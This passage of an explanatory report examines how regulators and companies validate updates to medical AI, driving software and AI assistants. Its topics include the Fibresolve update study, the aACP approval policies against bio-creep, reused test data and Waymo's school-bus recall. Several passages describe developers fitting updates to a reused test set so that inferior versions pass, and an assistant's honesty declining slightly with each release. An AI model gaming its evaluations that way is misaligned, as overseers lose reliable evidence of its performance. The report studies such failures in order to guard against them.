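| All without IPF, ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Thin-slice scans, IPF identified | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | +2.5 |
| Thin-slice scans, others ruled out | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) | +2.1 |

Version 2 passed on the full group. The lower bounds of its 95% confidence intervals were 34.4% for sensitivity and 83.0% for specificity, both above the inherited thresholds, and its differences from version 1 were well inside the margin. The thin-slice group alone was too small to settle whether specificity was high enough, because its confidence interval for specificity ran from 76.0% to 90.4%.

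The evidence that version 2 is *better* is weak. The two versions disagreed on only 10 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report a paired test with a *p*-value of 1.00, which matches a test of whether one version diagnoses IPF more often than the other. Each version diagnosed it in 63 patients, so the test found no difference, but this doesn't show that the versions are equally accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the improvements were not statistically significant, yet they also claim that the improvements mean better diagnostic assessments for patients. The versions disagreed on ten patients, too few to support that claim.

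The lung measurement was missing for 29 of the 300 patients, so version 2 ran version 1 for them. The two versions had to give the same result for these patients, so only the other 271 tested the new network. The extra inputs also brought no improvement where the program was weakest, in patients whose lung capacity was still above 75% of the expected value. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases in that group.

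### Keeping the test while resetting the results

IMVARIA recruited no new patients and kept the same test patients, their scans and diagnoses, the two endpoints and the training patients. The new evidence was version 2's 300 answers and their comparison with version 1's. The company did not add version 1's correct answers to version 2's, although a trial statistician who borrows old data would do so.

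The company scored the same patients with both versions. If it had tested the versions on separate groups, chance differences between the groups could have hidden a real difference between the versions. It would also have needed about eight times as many IPF patients per version to compare sensitivity as precisely.

A company that uses the same test repeatedly can learn to pass it. Suppose a company built ten candidate updates, all as sensitive as version 1, and tried each on these patients. If the updates' errors were independent, the luckiest would on average look about 8 points more sensitive, more than twice the gain reported for version 2. Real updates of one program would share many errors, which would reduce this effect but not remove it. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a single pre-specified modification, which is the right protection as long as nobody tried others first.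 FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

Reused patient data also become dated. The records used in PUFAIR date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison can't reveal problems that arise only with scanners or patients unlike those of that period. The FDA asks how a company will supplement or replace old data as patients and care change. The Fibresolve paper acknowledges that its study is no substitute for a test on an independent group.

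Another problem with the 10-point margin is that it depends on the size of the original study. The company based it on the lower limit of version 1's measured performance, which for sensitivity was 31.0%, 10 points below the estimate of 41.0%. A smaller study would have given a wider interval, and so a more lenient margin for every later update. It would make more sense to base the margin on how many extra missed cases doctors could accept. A 10-point drop in sensitivity here would mean missing about eight of the 34 patients whom version 1 identified.

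In this case the inherited endpoint was much stricter than the margin. At the usual 5% level, a version has to identify at least 33 of the 83 IPF patients to show that its sensitivity is above 30%. Version 1 identified 34, so an update could identify only one fewer and still pass. A device that had cleared its original threshold easily would not have this protection, so its margin would matter a great deal.

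### How many devices have a plan

Few companies have used pre-authorised change plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 (5.4%) (letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Of the plans, 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way to notify users. About a quarter had no reported arrangement for notifying users. Among devices that had one, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 30% used direct correspondence.

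Almarie and colleagues found that plans were much more common. They read FDA's public summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 and counted 28 plans (16.7%). If both counts are right, 2023 and 2025 had only 15 plans between them, so the number fell from 28 in 2024 to at most 15 in 2025. That drop seems unlikely, because 2025 was the first full year after FDA finalised its guidance.

The two teams may have used different criteria for whether a device had a plan, and they may also have worked from different lists. Almarie and colleagues used FDA's list from May 2025, and any 2024 devices that FDA added later would lower the 16.7% share. Those additions would not lower the count of 28, so different lists can't be the whole explanation. By either team's figures, more than four in five devices have no plan.

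Dabek's team called the barriers "unidentified", but one small barrier is known. Baumhardt notes that a company can't establish a plan through a Special 510(k), a version of the 510(k) for changes to a company's own device. Twenty of the 168 devices in Almarie's count used that route, which leaves well over a hundred that could have had a plan but did not.

### Europe's exemption and a proposal for running it

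The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts some planned changes from a new assessment. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, must put each system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this, roughly, as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. This exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after release, whereas a US plan can also cover a version that engineers retrain by hand, as IMVARIA's did.

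*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the meaning of "substantial" is still unclear and that no EU instrument sets up a route equivalent to a PCCP. Manufacturers must also comply with the EU's separate law on medical devices. A 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed its high-risk duties, so the exemption has no track record yet. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) adds that the amendment lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

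Neither the US guidance nor the EU law specifies which numbers should trigger a release or a rollback. AEGIS is a proposed system for making those decisions by rules fixed in advance. Whenever a company retrains its model, AEGIS tests the new version on a fixed set of patients, then approves it, conditionally approves it, refers it to clinicians for review or rejects it. It separately checks the version already in use and raises an alarm if that version seems to be at risk.

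This separation is the best feature of the proposal, because a company that only asks whether to release an update may correctly reject it and never notice that the old version has also become dangerous.

Afdideh and colleagues tested the system on a model for predicting sepsis, with a fixed test set of 4,067 patients. They retrained the model ten times and distorted some of the later data to provoke different decisions. The drift score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the incoming data differ from the earlier data.

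| Round | Incoming data | New version's sensitivity | Drift score | Decision on new version | Alarm about released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The original hospital | 72.3% | 0 | Approval | No |
| 6 | Another hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Conditional approval | No |
| 7 | Clean, but with other-hospital data mixed into the training set | 70.2% | 0 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approval | Yes |
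| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 1.00 | Rejection | Yes |

In round 7, the new version's sensitivity was above the absolute floor but 2.1 points below the original version's. The rules allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so AEGIS referred the new version to clinicians. In round 8, the new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the original's, yet AEGIS approved it. On the stated tolerance alone, clinicians should have reviewed that version too. A company using such a system would need someone to check the system's decisions against the written rules.

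By round 10, the model's sensitivity had collapsed, but its ROC-AUC, a score for how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, had fallen only from 0.922 to 0.912. That version could have passed under a plan that set its pass mark on ROC-AUC alone.

On real, undistorted data from two hospitals, the drift score detected every switch of hospital in batches of 500 patients or more, with no false alarms at the lower of its two thresholds. But it only detects changes in the patients' data. If the same readings came to mean something different, for example because of a new treatment, the score would not change. Afdideh and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and their thresholds as illustrative, so hospitals should not adopt those numbers as they stand.

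### Why a general-purpose assistant is harder to plan for

Fibresolve answers one yes-or-no question, and specialists can establish the right answer. A general-purpose assistant may write a contract, explain a rash and repair a database. No single set of 300 cases covers its intended use, and experts would disagree about the correct answer for many of its tasks. A plan could set a pass mark for each of a hundred tasks and still leave out most of what people do with the product.

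The changes are also hard to foresee. In FDA's intensive-care example, retraining gave the software an ability nobody had planned, which took the new version outside the plan. Developers often retrain general-purpose models specifically to give them new abilities. A plan loose enough to cover those abilities would give the company almost unlimited discretion, while a strict one would send most major updates back to the regulator.

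Reusing old cases works less well for chatbots, because a user's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, while a scan is the same whichever program reads it. A company that replays old conversations to a new version can fairly test only the first reply, since people wrote the later messages in response to a different system. FDA asks a related question about devices, which is whether a database of stored cases is enough or people need to use the modified device.

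The method could still work for parts of an assistant that have a defined job, such as a filter that blocks instructions for self-harm. The company could collect messages that the filter should and shouldn't block, have experts label them, and set the largest acceptable loss of sensitivity before it changes the filter. It could do much the same when it stores a model at lower numerical precision, because the aim is to leave the behaviour unchanged. But a filter that passes its own test may fail when the company replaces the model behind it, so the company would also have to test the two together, as an impact assessment requires for a medical device.

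Building a narrow medical product on a general-purpose model restores a clear intended use, but the device maker can lose control over changes to the product. Khan and Saeed warn that the model's provider may retrain it and so alter the product's clinical behaviour without any action by the company or hospital that uses it. They recommend contracts that oblige the provider to supply technical documentation. Documentation helps the device maker understand a change, but a plan like Fibresolve's also requires time to test it, so the maker needs the right to keep the old model running until the new one has passed.

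## Many acceptable updates that add up to a worse device

IMVARIA tested one update to Fibresolve against one margin. A company that retrains its software every few months will run that kind of test dozens of times. If each new version becomes the standard for the next, the small losses in performance that the margin allows can add up to a large one.

Suppose a company may release any update that loses less than one percentage point of sensitivity compared with the version in service. It releases ten updates that each lose 0.9 points. All ten pass, but together they lower sensitivity from 90% to 81%. Of every 1,000 sick patients, the device now misses 190 instead of 100.

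A strict statistical test would make this exact sequence unlikely. Even if two versions disagreed on only 3% of sick patients, a company would need to test about 185,000 sick patients to have an 80% chance of showing that a true loss of 0.9 points is below 1 point. With far fewer patients, the update would pass little more than 5% of the time. But if the company only checked whether the measured loss was under 1 point, the update would pass more than half the time. Smaller losses would pass either test more often.

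### Where the term comes from

The name for this gradual decline, bio-creep, comes from drug research. When an effective drug already exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial. The new drug passes if it is not worse by more than a set margin. Everson-Stewart and Emerson explain in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* that if each new drug is slightly worse than the one before, a series of successful trials could end with doctors accepting a drug that does nothing or causes harm. The speed of the decline depends partly on which drug researchers choose for comparison and on whether that drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials.

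Emerson later helped apply the idea to software. FDA's 2019 discussion paper on change plans gave no specific rules for approving an update. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) responded to it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They argue that the risk is greater for software than for drugs, because companies can change software quickly and study earlier results before designing the next version.

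### What counts as an acceptable update

The study measures a diagnostic program's performance by its sensitivity and specificity. An update is acceptable if neither falls by more than the margin, which is 5 percentage points in the simulations, and at least one rises.

This rule allows a company to trade sensitivity for specificity, or the reverse, and repeated trades can make both worse. Take a program with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second does the reverse. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both figures to 78.75%. After eight updates that alternate in this way, both are 75%.

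Feng and colleagues therefore call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier. They compared six policies for approving updates. Two of them, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, control errors over a whole series of updates. "aACP" stands for "automatic algorithmic change protocol".

| Policy | What the new version must be acceptable against | Error allowance | Guarantee over a series of updates |
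|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No updates allowed | None needed | The software never changes |
| Blind | Nothing | None | None |
| Reset | The version in service | 5% for every test | None |
| Baseline | The original version | 5% for every test | None |
| aACP-BAC | Every version approved so far | 0.2 bad approvals, shared by all tests in a window of 15 time points | At most 0.2 bad approvals expected in any window |
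| aACP-BABR | Every version approved so far | The same, but larger after proven improvements | At most 0.2 bad approvals expected for each expected new benchmark, plus 0.2 |

### How the two stricter policies spend their allowance

BAC stands for "bad approval count". Under this policy, the company tests a proposed update on patients whose data arrive after the proposal, since the developers may have trained on earlier data. It compares the update with the oldest approved version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. A bad update is unacceptable compared with at least one approved version. To be approved, it must wrongly pass the first such comparison, so its chance of approval is no higher than that test's error rate. The company can therefore run every comparison at the same error rate, however many old versions there are.

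The separate updates still have to share the allowance. If a company proposes one at every time point and divides the 0.2 evenly, each gets an error rate of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. When a test drops out of the window, the company can reuse that test's share. Otherwise, the allowance would eventually run out and later updates would have almost no chance of approval. But reuse also weakens the guarantee, because over ten windows the policy could make two bad approvals on average and still meet it.

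The BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") policy lets a company earn a larger allowance by improving its product. A version becomes a benchmark when further tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark on both sensitivity and specificity. One new benchmark within the window doubles the allowance to 0.4, and two triple it. A second allowance limits mistakes in naming benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues chose to reward benchmarks rather than approvals, because benchmarks have to keep getting better. If they rewarded approvals, a company could earn an unlimited allowance by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other.

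### Comparing with the last version or the original

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one, a developer kept proposing trades like those in the example above for 200 time points. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then alternated between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity and the number of bad approvals in the worst window, averaged over the runs. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

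| Policy | Steady decline: bad approvals | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: bad approvals | Rise and fall: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Blind | not reported | no better than chance | 15.0 | 71.1% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% |
| aACP-BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

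Reset failed in the first simulation because it compared each update only with the previous version. It approved about nine updates, and sensitivity ended 7 points below the original version's. Baseline stopped the decline because it compared each update with the original, so a version that had drifted far enough failed.

In the second simulation, Baseline did much worse than Reset. The original's sensitivity was about 70%, so once the software had improved to 80%, the company could release a version at 75% that still easily beat the original. Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad, while Reset approved about three.

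Comparing each update with the original device also doesn't solve the problem of repeated testing. An update just outside the margin has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. A company that submits twenty such updates, each tested on new patients, has up to a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

The FDA's recommended comparison with both the original and the current version would have caught the steady decline, but it could miss a decline that begins after an improvement. Software that improves from 70% to 80% can then fall back toward 70% through a series of small trade-offs, each acceptable compared with both the current version and the original. The two aACP policies avoid this problem by keeping every approved version, including the best ones, as a standard for later updates.

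### What the caution costs

A strict policy also delays good updates. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of these delays by averaging performance over the whole period, so a late improvement counts for less than an early one. In one simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients. In the other, each proposed update was 4 points better than the approved version on both sensitivity and specificity.

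| Policy | Average sensitivity, growing data | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| aACP-BABR | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| aACP-BAC | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| Fixed | 57.4% | 68.2% |

With growing data, most of the loss in sensitivity came from testing updates at all. Average sensitivity was 8 points lower under Reset than under blind approval, and another 1.5 points lower under either strict policy. With large improvements, average sensitivity was 1.8 points lower under aACP-BAC than under Reset, or 18 more missed cases per 1,000 sick patients while the better versions were awaiting approval.

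By the end of each simulation, the policies that allowed updates had reached nearly the same results. The paper's text gives an average difference of 4% between the final versions under aACP-BABR and Reset in the simulation with large improvements, but its results table lists both at 80.2%. The peer-reviewed version, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), repeats the 4% figure.

In the simulations with a constant patient population, neither strict policy averaged more than 0.04 bad approvals in any window, against the 0.2 permitted. Both were therefore more cautious than their guarantee required, and a better-tuned policy might approve good updates sooner. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither strict policy can control errors indefinitely without a large loss of average performance. As one possible solution, they suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an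 automatic policy handling updates in between.

### Using the same test patients again

The aACP policies require new patients with confirmed diagnoses for every update, which is expensive. Reusing the same test patients, as IMVARIA did, is cheaper, but over many updates a developer can gradually fit the software to them, even without seeing their records. Comparing each update with the right earlier version does not prevent this.

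Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who deliberately degrades a model through updates that pass testing. Four of the six authors worked at FDA. The initial model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases and, whenever one passed, made further changes in the same direction. When every test had a 10% error rate, at least one inferior update passed in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

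The first step of the remedy is to tell the developer only whether each update passed. The second proposal can then depend only on a single yes or no, so there are two possible second proposals, four possible third ones, and so on. Fifteen updates give 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests, although the developer will run only 15. The simplest correction is to divide the total allowed error rate equally among all the possible tests. If the total is 10%, each test is allowed an error rate of about 1 in 330,000, which is so strict that many good updates fail.

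Feng and colleagues recover much of this loss by passing on an approved update's share of the allowance to the tests that follow it. They also take into account that successive versions of one program tend to make the same mistakes, so each new test offers less opportunity for a lucky pass than a test of an unrelated program would. In their most effective method, the developer writes down in advance exactly how they expect to update the model. The closer the actual updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction.

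In the first simulation, all the corrected methods kept the chance of approving any inferior update to 10%. In the second, the developer's updates were mostly good. The simplest correction approved an average of two out of up to 15 updates, and the final AUC was 0.75. The method with a written plan approved an average of 5.5, and the final AUC was 0.80. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

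Developers give up useful information under these methods. When an update fails, engineers normally want to know by how much and on which patients, and those details would help them fit the next version to the test. A company could keep a separate set of cases for diagnosing failures, but it would have to label those too. FDA's list of research meant to inform the design of change control plans includes approval methods that reuse a central dataset.

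### When patients and medical practice change too

The guarantees of aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR depend on the patient population staying the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a population that changed so that old and new versions alternated in which performed better. Leaving the original in place gave an average sensitivity of 71.2%, while aACP-BAC averaged 68.7% because it approved versions that looked better only for a while.

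In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) proposes "learning to approve", a method that runs several approval policies at once instead of choosing one in advance. The policies range from blind approval to very cautious ones, and the method gives more influence to those that have recently done well. After each batch of patients, it multiplies a policy's weight by e^(−λ × loss), where the loss measures the policy's errors on that batch and λ sets how fast the method learns. In her simulations, λ averaged 1.6. At that value, if two policies started with equal weight, one with a loss of 0.1 per batch would have about 25 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.3 after ten batches.

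The software can also abstain and pass the patient to a doctor or order another test. Feng assigns each abstention a fixed loss, which makes a guarantee possible. If that loss is 0.10 and the margin is 0.06, the expected average loss over the whole period stays at or below 0.16, even if the developer proposes bad updates.

The guarantee requires a known limit on how much any version's performance can worsen from one period to the next, which a hospital may have no good way to set. Within weeks, the arrival of COVID-19 patients more than doubled the share of patients one sepsis program flagged, and few hospitals would have allowed for that in advance. The guarantee also covers only the average, so several good months can offset a very bad one, and it does not cover separate groups of patients.

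Users also lose the single, identifiable version that FDA's labelling advice assumes. The method usually blends the predictions of several versions and changes the blend after each batch. Each new blend counts as a new version here, so a doctor reporting a missed diagnosis would need to know the blend's weights that day.

Feng simulated four kinds of change, including one in which the patients changed whenever a conventional test approved an update. This can happen if the software changes how doctors work. The method with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best of the four fixed policies every time.

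Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to simulate a developer who, every quarter, retrained a model that predicted deaths. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Learning to approve kept the average loss at about 0.08, while blind approval did slightly better, at 0.075. Feng considers blind approval too risky to use, and her simulations support that view, but in this case caution had no measurable benefit. On Yelp reviews, where the model predicted a reviewer's star rating from the text, repeated conventional tests did best and her method came close.

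### No test on a real series of releases

None of these studies tested a policy on successive versions that a company had released. The researchers used real hospital records but invented the developers and their updates. Feng wrote in December 2020 that FDA had not yet approved any continuously evolving device, so there were no monitoring data from one.

Her reason is weaker now that dozens of devices have change plans. With the companies' test files and the old versions, researchers could work out what each policy would have approved. Until someone does, the simulations are good evidence that bio-creep can happen and that some policies prevent it, but they don't show how often it happens in practice.

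### What carries over to language models

Comparing each update with every approved version is the method that carries over most easily to AI assistants. If a company compares each new assistant only with the last one, honesty or caution can decline a little with every release, and an improvement in some other score can make each release look acceptable. Comparing new releases with the best earlier versions would reveal the decline, provided the company can still run them. A shared error allowance and a limit on what developers learn from a reused test also make sense for any kind of software.

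The guarantees are much harder to transfer to an AI assistant because they need a right answer for every case. In the Yelp test, the reviewer had already supplied one, but nobody does this for most of what an assistant writes. A company can use another model to grade the answers, but if it then updates the grader, the scores may change even if the assistant hasn't.

Labelling new data for each update can take a lot of work when the harm is rare. Suppose a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and a company wants an 80% chance of showing that a harmless update has not doubled that rate. At a 5% error rate, the company would need to review about 120,000 conversations from each version. At the 1% or so that aACP-BAC might allow, it would need about 200,000 from each, and new ones for the next update.

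The rule also gets harder to meet as the number of measures grows, because an update must be acceptable on all of them. This is manageable with just sensitivity and specificity. But if a company tracks 100 behaviours, and each test passes a harmless update 95% of the time, that update has less than a 1% chance of passing them all if the results are independent. The company would have to concentrate on the few behaviours that matter most and accept that the others could gradually get worse. The rule also requires at least one improvement, so the company would have to count cost or speed as a measure for an update that only makes the model cheaper or faster to pass.

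Assistants in ordinary use fail another condition of the 2021 paper, which covers only software whose predictions do not change the outcome. Software that reads scans does not alter whether the patient has lung disease, but an assistant's advice can change what a user does next, so the company can't observe what would have happened with the old version's advice. Comparing randomly chosen groups of users can show the average difference, but each comparison requires keeping some users on the old version.

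A filter that blocks instructions for self-harm is much more like a medical test, and the company can easily run every old filter on newly labelled messages. The filter could abstain by sending doubtful messages to a human moderator. But some users will change their wording once they find out what a new filter blocks, so the company would need new messages from both before and after the release.

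## Automated driving: do miles driven by old software count for the new release?

A company can test a new driving program on recorded traffic, much as IMVARIA tested its update on stored scans. But fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes an enormous number of miles of ordinary driving, and the company will probably change the software many times while it collects them.

### How many miles it takes

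*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research institute, calculates how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

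That minimum assumes that nobody dies. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for records with failures, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would show a rate no higher than that.

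Fleets are much larger now. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, one release would reach 275 million miles in about 16 months, but a release may last only weeks. The one that led to Waymo's school-bus recall was in broad use for about eight weeks in autumn 2025, or about 32 million miles at 4 million a week. Even with no deaths, that mileage would show only that the death rate was below about 9 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate. If every release resets the count, mileage alone cannot show that the cars' death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

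### Waymo's pooled record

Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. On its public data hub, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026 and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
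| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies to one system whose risk stays constant and that causes no deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

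Waymo defends pooling miles across software releases partly by arguing that smaller groups of miles have less statistical power. It adds that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Its count was about 220.6 million in March 2026, so nearly a fifth of the total came in the following three months. Waymo also notes that studies of automatic emergency braking combine several manufacturers' systems.

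Its best argument is that the pooled record measures how the service as a whole has affected crash rates, while the decision to release new software depends on separate tests and on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use. This is reasonable, but it means nobody should cite the 95% figure as evidence about the latest release.

A bad release would barely change the crash rate pooled across all releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 32 million of the 271.3 million miles, Waymo's overall injury-crash rate would go from 82% below that of human drivers to 80% below.

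The argument about statistical power also fails for injuries. At Waymo's usual rate, a release that drove 32 million miles would have about 21 injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 120 over the same distance. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.4 to 1.0 injury crashes per million miles, far below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo could therefore publish an injury rate for each major release. Readers could use these rates to detect a doubling in injury crashes, but probably not a 25% increase.

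Another limitation analysts have raised is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A release that extends the service to other roads would need new evidence even if the software had not changed.

### A fault that arrived with an update

On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

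The feature had been present before August, but the behaviour had not appeared, so there was no sign of it in the millions of miles driven earlier. It did not show up in the crash record afterwards either, because none of the cars hit anyone. Waymo found the fault in October, while investigating why its cars were passing school buses more often.

The company installed a fix on all its driverless cars between 5 and 17 November, before its next regular release. In December it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault.

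### What showed that the fix worked

The recall report says that the fix followed "successful validation", but does not describe the tests or give the number of school-bus encounters or the failure rates before and after the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled school-bus encounters better than human drivers. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

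The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence from bus cameras that film passing vehicles. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Cars still waiting for the fix might explain some of those five, but they can't explain the three or more incidents that the district reported after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025).

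Another violation, on 12 January 2026, seems to have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers and still break the law repeatedly.

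The November fix might have worked perfectly and still not have prevented this. A test of whether the car wrongly decides it is blocking a bus does not cover the remote assistant's answers. Parents and schools needed evidence for the broader claim that the cars would stay stopped for school buses.

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. Waymo had also tested its software on the district's buses in December. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, counts two failed fixes. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a problem is fixed.

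In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

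That reply is evidence of progress. Waymo's 12 citations fell within about seven weeks, and at that pace a school month with none would have less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring. But the period since March includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first incident Waymo traced to the fault. If Waymo changed the software again after November, the months without citations also reflect later versions and are weak evidence about the original fix. To compare versions, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses each one encountered and how often it drove past them.

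### How much credit an old record deserves

Software reliability researchers have studied the same problem in nuclear plants, where a new safety system may replace one with years of good service. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked what an assessor may conclude from the old system's record when the new system is probably, but not certainly, at least as good.

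They measure reliability by the probability that a system fails on a demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act, such as an encounter with a stopped school bus. They assume that the old and new systems do the same job in the same conditions, that failures on different demands are independent and equally likely, and that the tests resemble real use. Independence is doubtful for a fleet, because several cars with the same fault may meet the same bus at the same stop. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), two of the four researchers later showed how to relax the independence assumption.

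The power prior asks the assessor to choose a weight for the old data. Littlewood and colleagues ask for a probability *c* that the new system is no worse than the old one. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that probability and uses whichever gives the worst answer. If the old system's failure probability is known to be *p*, the new system's expected failure probability is at most

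*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1.

The second term is large because nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs rules out a new system that fails every time.

The table gives the highest expected number of failures per 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses for a new driving program when the old one fails at 1 in 10,000. The last two columns use a related formula for a system that has completed a number of tests without failure.

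| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests of the new version | After 100 clean tests | After 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 101 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1,001 | 4.9 | 1.4 |

With 99% confidence and no tests, 100 of the 101 expected failures come from the 1% doubt. Even if the old program failed only once in a million encounters, the bound would still be about 100 per 10,000. Once the old record is good, more miles on the old software barely lower the bound, so the company should put its effort into the new version.

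The first tests of the new version are very valuable because they rule out the worst possibilities. A program that fails every time can't pass a single test. After 100 clean tests, the most damaging possibility left is a program that fails about once in 100 encounters, which would have a fair chance of passing them all.

### Small deteriorations take much longer to rule out

The table gives an average over everything the assessor thinks possible, so it is a poor guide to whether the update has made things slightly worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies conservative Bayesian methods to automated vehicles, warns that the most cautious starting assumption depends on the question. An assumption that is cautious about the average can give optimistic answers about a confidence limit.

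Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one and wants to be 99.9% sure that it does not fail as often as 1 time in 100. That takes about 230 encounters without a failure. Becoming equally sure that the failure rate has not doubled, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, takes about 23,000. Even if the new version is exactly as good as the old one, it has only a 10% chance of completing that many without a failure.

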